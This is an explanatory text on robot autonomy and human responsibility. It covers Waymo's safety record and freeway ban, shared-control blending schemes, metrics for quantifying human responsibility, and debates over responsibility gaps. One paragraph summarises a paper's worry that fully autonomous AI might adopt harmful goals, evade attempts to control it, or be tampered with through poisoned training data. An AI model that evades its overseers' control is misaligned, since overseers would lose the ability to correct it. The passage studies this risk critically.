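Several robots have reached full autonomy for a narrow task, including a robot vacuum cleaning a single room, the gallbladder surgery system SRT-H, and a Waymo car completing a trip without requesting help. Each still needs people for a larger version of its task.

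Whether a robot counts as fully autonomous depends on how broadly the task is defined. A critic can always expand the task to include something people do, such as building or buying the robot, and a company can narrow it until its robot passes. The fair test is whether the robot can do the job that the company says it can do alone. Robots still need people's help to run a taxi service, perform a whole surgical operation or keep house.

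### What people would lose

Even if a robot could do one of these jobs alone, its owners might be wrong to want it to. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that, in a group doing fast, complicated work, little could be more troublesome than a colleague who is excellent alone but cannot coordinate with anyone. They believe machines will need to be good at teamwork as well as at the task itself.

Bradshaw and colleagues also deny that a machine simply replaces the person who used to do the work. If a household robot does the cleaning, its owner has the new job of setting its goals and checking its progress, which requires different skills. The total amount of human work does not necessarily fall either. They cite a "law of stretched systems", under which organisations use any improvement to do more work or to do it faster. The US Navy hoped that more capable machines would let it run large ships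 with smaller crews, but Bradshaw and colleagues think this hope ignored how much the remaining sailors and machines would depend on one another.

The point about teamwork is right for work that people and robots do together, such as lifting a patient. It doesn't count against full operational autonomy everywhere, because that only requires a robot to work without an operator. A robot carrying linen through a hospital can do that, though it still has to give way to porters and tell a nurse when it will arrive. The law of stretched systems is also a weaker objection than it seems. If a hospital uses the time a robot saves to treat more patients, the robot has done some good even if the staff are as busy as before.

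Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) object to a more alarming kind of machine in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. They define fully autonomous AI as a system that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They fear that such a system might adopt goals that harm people, evade attempts to control it, or do serious damage after an attacker has tampered with its training data. They also consider the objection that people are a bottleneck and that removing them would speed up progress, and answer that people would then have nothing meaningful to contribute and would lose their sense of value.

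Most of these fears concern systems that choose their own goals. They give little reason to worry about a robot vacuum or an airport shuttle, which can run without an operator but does a job that somebody chose for it. Adewumi and colleagues rightly make an exception for weapons. In their view, a weapon that adapts to its surroundings is dangerous without oversight, even if it never changes its objective. Killing the wrong person can't be undone, so it is a mistake to remove a human who could notice the error in time to stop it.

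### When a person in the loop makes things worse

Some robots work where nobody can step in soon enough to help, so they need full autonomy, at least for hours at a time. A radio signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so an engineer who sees a rover sliding towards a ditch is seeing what happened minutes earlier. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct distant spacecraft with no human in the loop because waiting for instructions from Earth would have stopped a spacecraft from dealing with urgent problems or taking unexpected chances to do science.

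The same problem arises on Earth over much shorter times. A car crash, for example, can develop too fast for a remote agent to prevent it. An enemy can also jam the link between a drone and its pilot, and the Defense Science Board lists communication links among the main weaknesses of unmanned systems. A robot that relies on a remote person for its safety is therefore unsafe when the connection is too slow or fails.

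Keeping a person in reserve also carries risks, because a supervisor who has watched a machine work perfectly for hours may take over late or badly when it fails. A robot that stops by itself can therefore be safer than one that hands control to a person when something goes wrong. For the same reason, SAE International's Level 3, which relies on a person to take over, may be more dangerous than Level 4, which does not, even though Level 3 sounds more cautious. This gives car makers a reason to skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4.

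Privacy can be another reason to want a robot that works without an operator. When a household robot needs remote help with the laundry, a stranger may see into the owner's bedroom through the robot's cameras.

None of this makes full autonomy the right goal everywhere. Bradshaw and colleagues' seventh myth is the belief that full autonomy is possible and *always* desirable. They are right that it is not always desirable, and they accept that there is a good case for minimising human involvement in some factory jobs. Whether to remove the operator depends on whether she could prevent serious harm in the time available, and on the drawbacks of her involvement. A blanket policy of either removing or keeping people would leave out one of these considerations.

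### Waymo's record and California's freeway ban

Robotaxis provide the most evidence on what happens when a company removes the driver. By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area. They were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. The comparison includes every such crash, whoever was at fault.

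The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, including 55 fewer serious ones. Its percentages imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers, and about three serious crashes, compared with about 58. With so few serious crashes, a few more would noticeably change the 95 per cent figure, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large.

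An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, also found that Waymo's cars had fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The rate was 68 per cent lower across four areas, although it was higher in Austin. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study's figure is lower than Waymo's, but the two do not conflict because the study covers earlier years and a different kind of crash.

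Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. An early-2026 edition of Waymo's figures used human crash rates for surface streets, so its comparison with human drivers is a poor guide to freeway safety. The cars can also request guidance from remote staff. Their record is strong evidence that a car can be safe without a driver, but it doesn't show how safe the same cars would be without any human help.

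Waymo has had to withdraw its freeway service twice in 2026. It stopped driverless freeway rides in May. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that the company then filed a software recall over 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Freeway rides gradually returned from late July. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a freeway in San Francisco.

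California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collision, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The company still paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. These had been available in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The Californian ban will last until Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Its taxis still operate on surface streets, and it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

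The ban is compatible with the crash figures, because crash rates measure harm that has already occurred and a regulator also has to consider harm that nearly occurred or soon might. People working in a closed lane do not expect a taxi to drive into it. Remote staff may not offer much protection against this kind of error, since a closure that the car fails to recognise would not prompt it to request their help.

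The episode also shows why a claim of full autonomy needs to specify an operating domain. The department judged that cars that could work without a driver on San Francisco's streets could not safely do so on nearby freeways. Waymo had defined the domain too broadly, and the regulator narrowed it. The cars were still autonomous on city streets, but people had to decide where their autonomy was good enough and revise that decision when the evidence changed.

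### Should people still be allowed to drive?

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people who want to keep driving may have to justify it. In *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that the law should forbid humans to drive once the cars pose less risk to other people. Compared with a safe driverless car, they argue, an ordinary human driver is like a robot that drives like a drunk, and nobody would allow that robot on the road.

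The argument assumes that how much risk people may impose on others depends on the alternatives. Societies have tolerated deaths from human driving partly because the alternative was to give up cars. If people can travel just as easily in a safer vehicle, the pleasure of driving looks like a weak excuse for endangering pedestrians. This is persuasive up to a point, since we would judge a surgeon the same way if she kept using a riskier technique because she enjoyed it.

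An obvious objection to banning human driving is that some drivers are much safer than others. Drunk, tired and reckless drivers cause a disproportionate share of serious crashes, so a sober, attentive driver in a car with automatic braking is much safer than the average that Waymo uses for comparison. Banning her from driving would improve safety less than that comparison suggests. A ban would also be especially hard on people who cannot afford a driverless car or who live where none operates. Sparrow and Howard can reply that a ban should wait until the cars are cheaper and more widespread, but then their conclusion applies to a later and less certain future.

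Writers also disagree about how much safer the cars should be. Sparrow and Howard require only that they be safer than human drivers. Reimer, as Nusca reports, thinks that the public expects more of robots than of humans, and that automated vehicles will have to be "magnitudes safer" to win acceptance. This prediction does not show that the public is right to demand so much, and more people will die in the meantime if the public holds out for perfection.

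Waymo's figures suggest that Sparrow and Howard's condition may already hold on mapped streets in a few American cities, but not that it holds on freeways or icy rural roads. Even where it does hold, their argument is about who should drive, so it gives a city a reason to ban human driving but no reason to dismiss the staff who respond when a car requests help.

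## How do a person and a robot share control?

A person and a computer steer some machines together. This makes it harder to tell who did what than with a robotaxi, whose staff answer its requests for guidance but do not steer it. Suppose a woman drives a powered wheelchair down a hospital corridor. She pushes the joystick, a laser scanner detects a pillar ahead, and the chair turns in a direction that neither her input nor the software alone would have produced. If the chair hits the pillar, an investigator will want to know how much of the movement was hers.

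### At the same time, in turns, or on request

Under simultaneous control, each command to the motors depends on both the person and the software. Engineers use this arrangement in wheelchairs, exoskeletons, surgical robots and driver assistance.

A person and a robot can share control by taking turns. A rescue worker may steer a robot into a collapsed building, then let it drive itself while she looks for survivors. Pete Trautman's *A Unified Approach to 3 Basic Challenges in Shared Autonomy* (2015) lists three ways to decide how much autonomy the robot has at a given moment: the robot decides, a supervisor decides, or they decide together. This choice affects responsibility, because a person can hardly be held responsible for what happens while she is in control if she didn't know that control had passed to her.

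Handovers can be dangerous even when the person starts them. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, Trautman (2016) describes a driver who looks up from a book, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. If grabbing the wheel gives her complete control, a car that was driving safely may swerve into traffic.

A robot can also keep the controls and ask for help when it needs it, as Waymo's cars and the most capable supervised robots in Li's review do. Designers then have to decide when the robot should ask, which depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. A 5 per cent chance of giving a patient the wrong pills would justify interrupting someone, though the same chance of putting a sock in the wrong drawer would not. The robot has to estimate these chances itself, so, like Waymo's cars, it may never ask for help when it is confidently wrong.

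### From the joystick to the motors

Simultaneous control usually runs as a loop. The software reads the person's input, infers what she is trying to do, plans an action towards that goal, and combines the plan with her input to produce a command for the robot. The robot moves, she reacts, and the loop starts again. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a paper on shared control for navigation, calls the main components intent estimation, planning and policy blending.

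The software infers the user's goal by estimating probabilities. A robotic arm might have a glass on its left and a phone on its right, with nothing yet to suggest which one the user wants. If people are three times as likely to push the joystick left when they want the glass as when they want the phone, one push to the left raises the probability of the glass from 50 to 75 per cent. A second push raises it to 90 per cent, if the software treats the pushes as independent evidence. But the user may be pushing left only to get round a vase on the way to the phone. In that case, each push raises the probability the software gives to the wrong goal, and its help gets in the user's way.

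*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) describes two main ways to combine the person's input with the robot's plan. In policy blending, the person and the software each produce a command, and a formula mixes them. In policy shaping, the software takes the person's input into account when it plans, and only the software's command reaches the motors.

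Blending is simple and common, but the person's and the robot's commands may differ in kind, as when a joystick with two directions controls an arm with six joints. Shaping avoids this problem but requires more computation. Studies that Yousefi and colleagues cite found that users were less comfortable with shaping, even in some situations where it performed better, possibly because the person no longer moves the machine directly and has to trust the software to interpret her.

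Yousefi and colleagues chose shaping for a feller-buncher, a large forestry machine that cuts trees and gathers the trunks. Operators can take years to become skilled with such machines, which are too powerful for trial and error in the field. Their system can slide between fully manual and fully autonomous operation, and in their case study it coped particularly well with an operator whose commands were erratic and uncooperative. That is reassuring for safety, but it also means the machine may do something quite different from what its operator commands.

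### Two safe choices and one collision

The standard form of blending is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_robot

Here u is the command sent to the motors, u_human is the person's input, such as how far she pushes the joystick to one side, and u_robot is the command the software would send if it were driving alone. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of the mixture, so the software has no effect at a = 0 and full control at a = 1. Designers may fix a in advance, or have it rise when the software computes a high confidence in its path or the person's input seems unreliable.

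Return to the wheelchair and the pillar. Let −1 mean steering left of the pillar, +1 steering right of it, and 0 going straight ahead. The user steers left, the software steers right, and a is 0.5:

u = 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0

The chair drives straight into the pillar that both were trying to avoid. Changing the weight does not solve the problem. If the pillar blocks every direction between −0.5 and +0.5, the chair will hit it whenever a is between 0.25 and 0.75. Below that range the user gets little help, and above it the software overrides a safe choice. Trautman (2015) uses a similar example in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* to show that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe.

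Both commands caused the collision, since the chair would have missed the pillar if the user had steered right or the software had steered left. The equal weights of 0.5 are a setting in the software, not a measure of each side's responsibility. Either command would have been safe by itself, and the mistake was the designers' decision to average them. Trautman described the problem in 2015, so designers who make that decision now would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.

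A collision guard that ignores the person's input when it looks unsafe would not have helped here, because the input was safe. The guard would have to check the blended command instead, and it would still need a way to choose between left and right.

A guard can also overrule a person who has information the robot lacks. Trautman imagines a robot in a crowded hallway, heading for a service lift on the far side of the crowd. The operator hears that the passenger lift is about to arrive, realises the crowd will soon clear, and tells the robot to go straight ahead. The guard detects only people in the way, so it rejects the instruction and sends the robot towards the wall, where the robot gets caught at the edge of the crowd as people move to the passenger lift.

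### Keeping several plans open

Trautman proposes instead that the software keep considering several possible paths until it has compared them with what the person seems to want. It assigns probabilities to the paths the person might intend and to the paths the robot could take, with unsafe paths getting almost none. It then looks for the most probable combination of the two, giving extra weight to pairs of paths that lie close together, a closeness Trautman calls "agreeability".

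A simplified calculation shows how this would help the wheelchair user. Suppose the software gives going right a weight of 0.6 and going left a weight of 0.4, and assigns a probability of 1 to her wanting to go left. One formula for agreeability is exp(−d²/2γ), where d is the distance between the two paths and γ sets how closely the robot must follow the person. If γ is 1, a path identical to hers scores 1, and a path two units away scores about 0.14. Going right therefore gets 0.6 × 0.14, or about 0.08, and going left gets 0.4 × 1, or 0.4, so the chair goes left, although the software alone would have gone right.

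If she steers straight at the pillar instead, left and right are equally far from her command, so the chair goes right because the software slightly prefers that side. The software doesn't need a separate rule about when to overrule her to handle this mistake.

Trautman proves that linear blending is the special case of his method where the software considers only one future for the person and one for the robot, and that blending is not generally the best solution when either has several plausible futures. The proofs are sound, but "best" means best according to the software's own probabilities. He concedes elsewhere that an overconfident model of the operator can give too much weight to a wrong command, while an underconfident one can make the robot disregard her commands. His 2015 paper includes no experiments. *Robot Trajectron V2* notes that researchers later applied his framework to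 wheelchairs in a form that reduces to linear blending, and objects that this overlooks how people's intentions vary and change.

The method also helps when the operator is far away. If her video is one second old and her command takes another second to arrive, the robot receives an instruction based on where things were two seconds earlier. Trautman suggests treating the late command as evidence of where she wanted to go. The older the command, the less certain the evidence and the more the robot relies on its own plan. The balance of control can therefore shift from moment to moment without anybody choosing to change it, so an investigator would have no fixed value of a to look up after an accident.

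### Calculating the human share

Another approach is to ignore the controls and look at how much difference the person makes to the results. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. An outcome that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In the simple case where a machine gives advice and a person decides, their formula is:

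human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome Z, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty left once the machine's advice Y is known. The human share is 0 if the advice always determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is unrelated to the advice.

Suppose a machine in a factory recommends accepting half the parts and rejecting the other half. A worker makes the final decision, and 10 per cent of the time she reverses the recommendation at random. Accepting and rejecting remain equally likely, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can be 90 per cent sure of the result, and the uncertainty left is:

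−0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Her share is therefore about 0.47. It is this high, though she changes only one decision in ten, because even occasional random reversals make the outcomes much harder to predict.

The score doesn't measure whether she is doing a good job. If the machine is always right, each of her reversals is a mistake, and she has spoiled a tenth of the decisions. If a second worker's machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, equally often for good and bad parts, and she catches every error without overruling a correct recommendation, her score is also 0.47, even though her inspection is perfect. A third worker who checks every part carefully and rightly agrees with the machine each time scores 0, as does a fourth who accepts every recommendation without looking.

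The measure tracks only causal influence, in the particular sense of the variation that a person adds to the results independently of the machine. A worker who reversed every recommendation would also score 0, because anyone who knew the advice could predict the outcome exactly. It would be odd to conclude from this score that she had no effect.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human operator who has the final word on whether to attack. They assume she is rational, knows how good the machine is and has some information of her own. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her share falls below 20 per cent, and if it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero. The result is the same whether she must approve each attack or can only veto it, as long as time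 is not a factor.

The operator's share can rise if the designers weigh false alarms against missed targets very differently from her, because a rational operator will then rely less on the machine, even if it is more accurate. In one calculation, a large difference raises the human share from less than 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that she will contribute much. An organisation can make her answerable for outcomes she hardly affects. But a low score does not by itself excuse her, because it measures how often she changes the outcome rather than whether she could. The operator in their example could refuse every attack. If she has good reason to doubt a target and time to refuse, she can be to blame for approving the attack even if her score is low. The low score is a better defence if the machine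 is her only source of information, since she then has no independent grounds for refusing.

The model also assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time, but a worker who is learning the job or getting tired will not have a stable share.

### Calculated and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts by having 60 students act as factory inspectors. Each student saw rectangles of different lengths and had to accept the short ones as intact and reject the long ones as defective. The lengths of intact and defective items overlapped, so students could not reliably tell them apart by length alone. A red or green light showed an automatic classifier's result. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost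 two for accepting a defective one.

Half the students had a harder task, with more overlap between long and short rectangles. Every student made 100 decisions with each of two classifiers, one that was right 69 per cent of the time and one that was right 87 per cent. The researchers compared the share the model predicted with the share they measured from the students' decisions. They also asked the students how much they had relied on the classifier and on themselves, and turned the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for felt responsibility.

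| Student's task | Classifier's accuracy | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Harder | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model predicted the order correctly. Students contributed less, and felt that they had, when the classifier was better or their own task was harder. The large discrepancy is in the second row, where students with the harder task should have left nearly everything to the better classifier but overestimated their own ability and kept overruling it. They would have done better by following the light. Their larger share made the outcome worse, which confirms in practice that the measure does not track merit.

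A second experiment gave 30 students the harder task and two very capable classifiers. One weighted errors the same way as the students' scoring scheme. The other was weighted so heavily towards catching defects that it flagged 99.6 per cent of them, along with 65 per cent of the intact items. The students' calculated share was 12 per cent with the first classifier and 73 per cent with the second, while their measured share was 43 and 85 per cent. Their felt responsibility rose from 2.3 with the first to 4.2 with the second. The students noticed that the classifier with the different weighting left more of the work to them, but the overconfidence seen in the first experiment appeared again.

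Across the six conditions, the correlation was 0.98 between the average calculated and measured shares, and 0.94 between the average measured and felt shares. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that every prediction is accurate, and one here was wrong by 34 percentage points. How responsible the students felt also depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on how much they had contributed.

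The questions used to measure "felt responsibility" were mostly about reliance. A separate question, closer to the ordinary meaning of responsibility, was whether a person using the classifier "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, the average answer was 5.9 out of 7 for the weaker classifier. For the better one, students with the harder task gave an average of 4.3, still slightly above the middle of the scale, although the human share calculated from the model was only 12 per cent. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the answers suggest that people think someone can remain responsible even when the machine does most of the work. Experiments on blame test this more directly.

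### Judging a single decision

An average share doesn't help much when investigating a single accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with the case of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive resigned, but whether he should have depends partly on how seriously a sensible person would have taken the warning, since such systems often raise false alarms.

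For single events, they use two scores. One compares the person's belief when she decided with what she would have believed from the machine's information alone and from her own alone. This score is 0 if her belief matches the one based on the machine's information, 1 if it matches the one based on her own, and 0.5 if both sources pointed to the same conclusion. If the machine acted entirely by itself, as when a car brakes automatically in an emergency, the human contribution is zero.

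The other score measures how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. It compares the expected value of what she did with that of the best available option. The best option scores 1, and worse ones score closer to 0. Scoring reasonableness separately is a clear improvement, because someone can contribute a great deal to a bad outcome while acting sensibly. But the analyst has to put numbers on how good or bad each outcome would be, and the formula is sensitive to those numbers. An action one unit of value below the best scores 0.37, and one two units below scores 0.14. Two investigators who agree about what happened could therefore reach different verdicts because they disagree about how bad the harm was.

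### Leaving others fewer options

None of these scores suits a robot moving through a crowd, where everyone is constantly in everyone else's way and even standing still has an effect. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure how far one agent's move reduces the options of another. An agent here can be a person, a robot or a vehicle. They divide space into cells and count the moves that each agent could make without a collision. The score is:

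(n_default − n_actual) / n_default

In this formula, n_actual is the number of safe moves the affected agent has, and n_default is the number it would have had if the other agent had made the default move, the one that local rules or customs prescribe. A score of 1 means that the other agent has left the affected agent no safe moves. A negative score means that the other agent has left it more safe moves than the default would have.

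In their simplest example, two agents stand in a lane and the default is to stay put. They step towards each other and collide. The first agent's step cuts the second's safe moves from six to five, a score of 1/6, or 0.17. The second agent's step cuts the first's from four to three, a score of 0.25. The second score is higher, even though both agents moved the same distance, because the first agent had fewer safe moves to begin with.

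The choice of default can reverse the result. If the custom is to keep moving two cells to the right, as on a busy road, the first agent's single step to the right leaves the second with five safe moves instead of the four the default would have left. The same step now scores −0.25 and counts as courteous. An agent that makes the default move always scores zero towards others. By this measure, a robotaxi that stands at a dark junction has no causal responsibility for the queue behind it if the default is to stop, but it does if the default is to take turns crossing. People have to agree on the rules of the road before they can use the formula, so the score is partly a judgement about how agents ought to behave.

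The measure also covers only a single instant, leaves out what led up to it and gives every available move the same probability. It cannot divide responsibility between the wheelchair user and her software, because they jointly control one body. It could help assess an encounter between the wheelchair and a pedestrian, though.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends the measure from cells to continuous movement, which is closer to how cars and robots travel. It also uses the measure in advance to help an agent choose a move that restricts others less.

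A further extension addresses a serious flaw in the original. If two agents block the same escape route, removing either one leaves it blocked, so each scores zero. In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that cuts across a group of pedestrians and crashes into four of them. For two of the four, the robot's individual score is zero because another pedestrian was blocking the same moves. Scoring the robot and that pedestrian as a group captures the options they took away together.

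George and colleagues then rank the agents in tiers. The top tier contains agents that restrict someone by themselves or as part of a group like this one. Lower tiers contain agents whose effect appears only after accounting for those in a higher tier. Under the test from legal theory, the robot would also count as a cause of both collisions if its move was enough to block the way without the pedestrian's move. The group measure adds a number that software can calculate, but that number measures only causation, and a pedestrian in the same tier as the robot may have done no more than walk down the street.

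## Does a robot that acts on its own leave nobody responsible?

Measures of causation can help show that a robot brought about an injury, but they don't show whether anyone deserves blame for it. Suppose a care home has a robot that helps residents out of their chairs and walks them to dinner. Its makers trained it to prevent falls and get people to the table on time, and it keeps learning on the job. After a few weeks, it learns that residents arrive sooner if it sets off the moment they are upright. One evening it does this with Ruth, who is 84 and started taking a new blood pressure tablet that morning. The tablet makes her dizzy when she stands up, and she falls and breaks her hip.

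Ruth's daughter wants to know who is responsible. The engineers had never programmed the robot to hurry and had never heard of Ruth. The manager had bought a product with a good safety record. The nurse on duty was giving out medicines at the other end of the building. The robot set off too soon, but blaming a machine seems pointless.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible in cases like this, although somebody ought to be. Their argument has four premises:

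1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it, and knew or should have known that it might happen.
2. Nobody had both enough control over the robot's act and enough knowledge of what it might do.
3. The robot cannot be to blame.
4. Somebody ought to be responsible for the harm.

If all four are true, Ruth's fall leaves a responsibility gap.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine gives the user control over it by telling her what it will do, usually in a manual. If she burns her house down with a candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns while it works fits neither case, because no manual can list everything it will do. Matthias adds that such a machine learns by trial and error, so its designers have to let it make mistakes. In one example,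 a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers could not predict the attack, and the commanding officer's orders did not determine it. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

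Matthias's argument requires only a machine whose learning makes it unpredictable. Sparrow's is about a machine that acts on its own beliefs, desires and values, and he claims that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. That claim is too strong even for human beings, since a gang leader who orders a murder is to blame for it even if the gunman was happy to do it. So the people behind a robot could still be to blame for what it does, even if it acts autonomously.

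### What did people need to foresee?

Nobody could have predicted that the robot would set off too soon with Ruth on that particular evening, but blame rarely requires such exact foresight. A driver who speeds past a school can be blamed for hitting a child even though she didn't know which child she might hit. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, makes a similar point about dangerous equipment that behaves at random. Someone who knows the danger and chooses to use the equipment can be responsible for the harm, even though she could neither predict nor fully control what it did.

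*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) distinguishes two senses in which a robot might be unpredictable. In the first, its designers and users have no idea what it will do. Letting such a robot play chess is harmless, but giving it a gun is reckless. In the second, its designers have tested it thoroughly but cannot rule out a rare failure. Its designers and users are then in the same position as anyone else who makes or uses a risky tool, and they are to blame if the risk was too high or they took too little care.

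In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors. This is true, but it doesn't excuse the manufacturer. Suppose the care robot's makers know from testing that it causes one serious fall in every 100,000 walks. If they have 500 robots in use and each makes 20 walks a day, they should expect a serious fall every ten days, or about 36 a year. They therefore know that people will be hurt, even though they can't know that Ruth will be one of them.

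The makers therefore have to decide whether that rate is acceptable and whether they could lower it. If they could have prevented most of the falls by adding a three-second pause that the robot could not unlearn, and didn't bother, they are to blame for Ruth's injury. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning machines without properly advertising their dangers. He treats this as separate from responsibility for the machine's particular act, but it may matter most to Ruth's daughter.

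It is harder to find someone to blame when the relevant knowledge is split between people. The engineers knew that the robot could change its pace, and the nurse knew that Ruth's tablet could make her dizzy, but nobody knew both facts, and either one alone gave little cause for alarm.

Even so, somebody decided how the robot would fit into the home. The manager could have foreseen that residents' health would change and asked how the robot would take account of it. If she never asked, she is at least partly to blame. A gap in responsibility remains only if nobody could reasonably have noticed that this information was missing. That can happen, particularly when several companies supply parts of a system, but also in a hospital with no robots, when one doctor prescribes a drug without knowing what another has prescribed. In such cases the gap comes mainly from how people have organised the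 work, rather than from the robot's autonomy.

### A partner or a tool?

Nyholm thinks philosophers have worried too much about responsibility gaps because they imagine robots acting independently. He accepts that robots are agents in a modest sense, since they pursue goals and follow rules. But people give them those goals, watch how they perform, and stop or modify them if they perform badly. So he sees their work as collaboration with a human in charge. He compares it to a bank robbery in which a child with a gun does most of the work under the supervision of an adult, who is responsible.

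Nyholm thinks a military robot would leave a real gap in responsibility if it appeared on a battlefield by magic, but not if engineers built it and officers sent it there. It is still difficult to decide which people are most responsible. He suggests asking who supervises the robot, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who broadly understands how it works. An investigator should also consider who owns it and what role each person has.

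In the care home, these questions have different answers. The nurse is best placed to watch and stop the robot, the manager wanted residents at dinner on time, and only the company understands how the robot learns. Nyholm's questions would help an investigator avoid overlooking someone, but he doesn't say how to weigh the answers against each other.

Köhler accepts that people supervise robots but denies that this makes them collaborators. Going for a walk together is different from happening to walk beside a stranger. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose theory Köhler thinks is the most favourable to Nyholm, two people walking together each intend that the two of them go for a walk, intend to do it through plans that fit together, and both know all this. The care robot needs no such intention to get Ruth to the dining room, and the staff need none to use it for that purpose.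 Giving one party authority over the other doesn't make them collaborators either, because people who act together under a boss still need a shared intention.

Köhler would compare the robot to a police dog. The trainer has to prepare the dog properly and warn its handler of the risks, and the handler has to keep it away from bystanders. If the dog bites someone because either of them neglected these duties, that person is responsible, even though the dog is an agent. If a dog and an unpredictable machine each have a 5 per cent chance of injuring a bystander, Köhler sees no moral difference between using the dog and using the machine. He thinks the duties should be stricter for robots, because people have more control over how a robot behaves.

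Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, allows for something closer to teamwork. If a nurse and a robot each support one of Ruth's arms as she stands, the nurse acts for a purpose and the robot performs a function, and the same result fulfils both. Miller calls robots' contributions to such tasks "joint doings", to distinguish them from the joint actions of people who share a goal. Like Porter and colleagues, he thinks a robot can have tasks but not duties. It might therefore hold an organisational role, such as moving furniture around a warehouse, but not an institutional role that carries moral duties, such as being a nurse.

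A care assistant walking Ruth to dinner would have had a duty to check that she was steady. When the home gave the task to a robot, it could not give the robot that duty as well. Somebody still had to make sure the check took place, either by designing the robot to do it or by sending a person. If the manager assumed that the duty had gone with the task, she can be blamed for that mistake.

Köhler's account fits the robots people use now better than Nyholm's does. In the bank robbery, the adult is clearly to blame because he intends the crime. Nobody at the care home or the company intended Ruth to fall, so if they are to blame, it is because they were careless. Köhler's comparison with tools makes it natural to ask what care they owed her, while Nyholm's model can make people seem responsible for whatever a robot does simply because they are in charge of it.

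### Does supervision close the gap?

The argument for a responsibility gap depends heavily on the robots being unsupervised. Matthias defines autonomous agents as machines that act without human supervision, and notes that their makers may not learn of a fault until much later. Sparrow concedes that his problem would not arise if a human operator had to approve every use of lethal force. But he expects this safeguard to be temporary, because the military advantages that lead armies to adopt robots also give them a reason to let the robots decide when to fire.

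Nyholm is right that people supervise most of today's robots, but he uses "supervision" broadly enough to cover both a driver who is ready to take the wheel and engineers who regularly update a car's software. Engineers who study the care robot's records a week after Ruth's fall can only prevent later falls. They control the robot's habits rather than any single act. If the robot had been hurrying residents for a month and the engineers should have noticed, they are to blame for letting it continue. But if that evening was the first time it hurried anyone, their supervision made no difference to Ruth.

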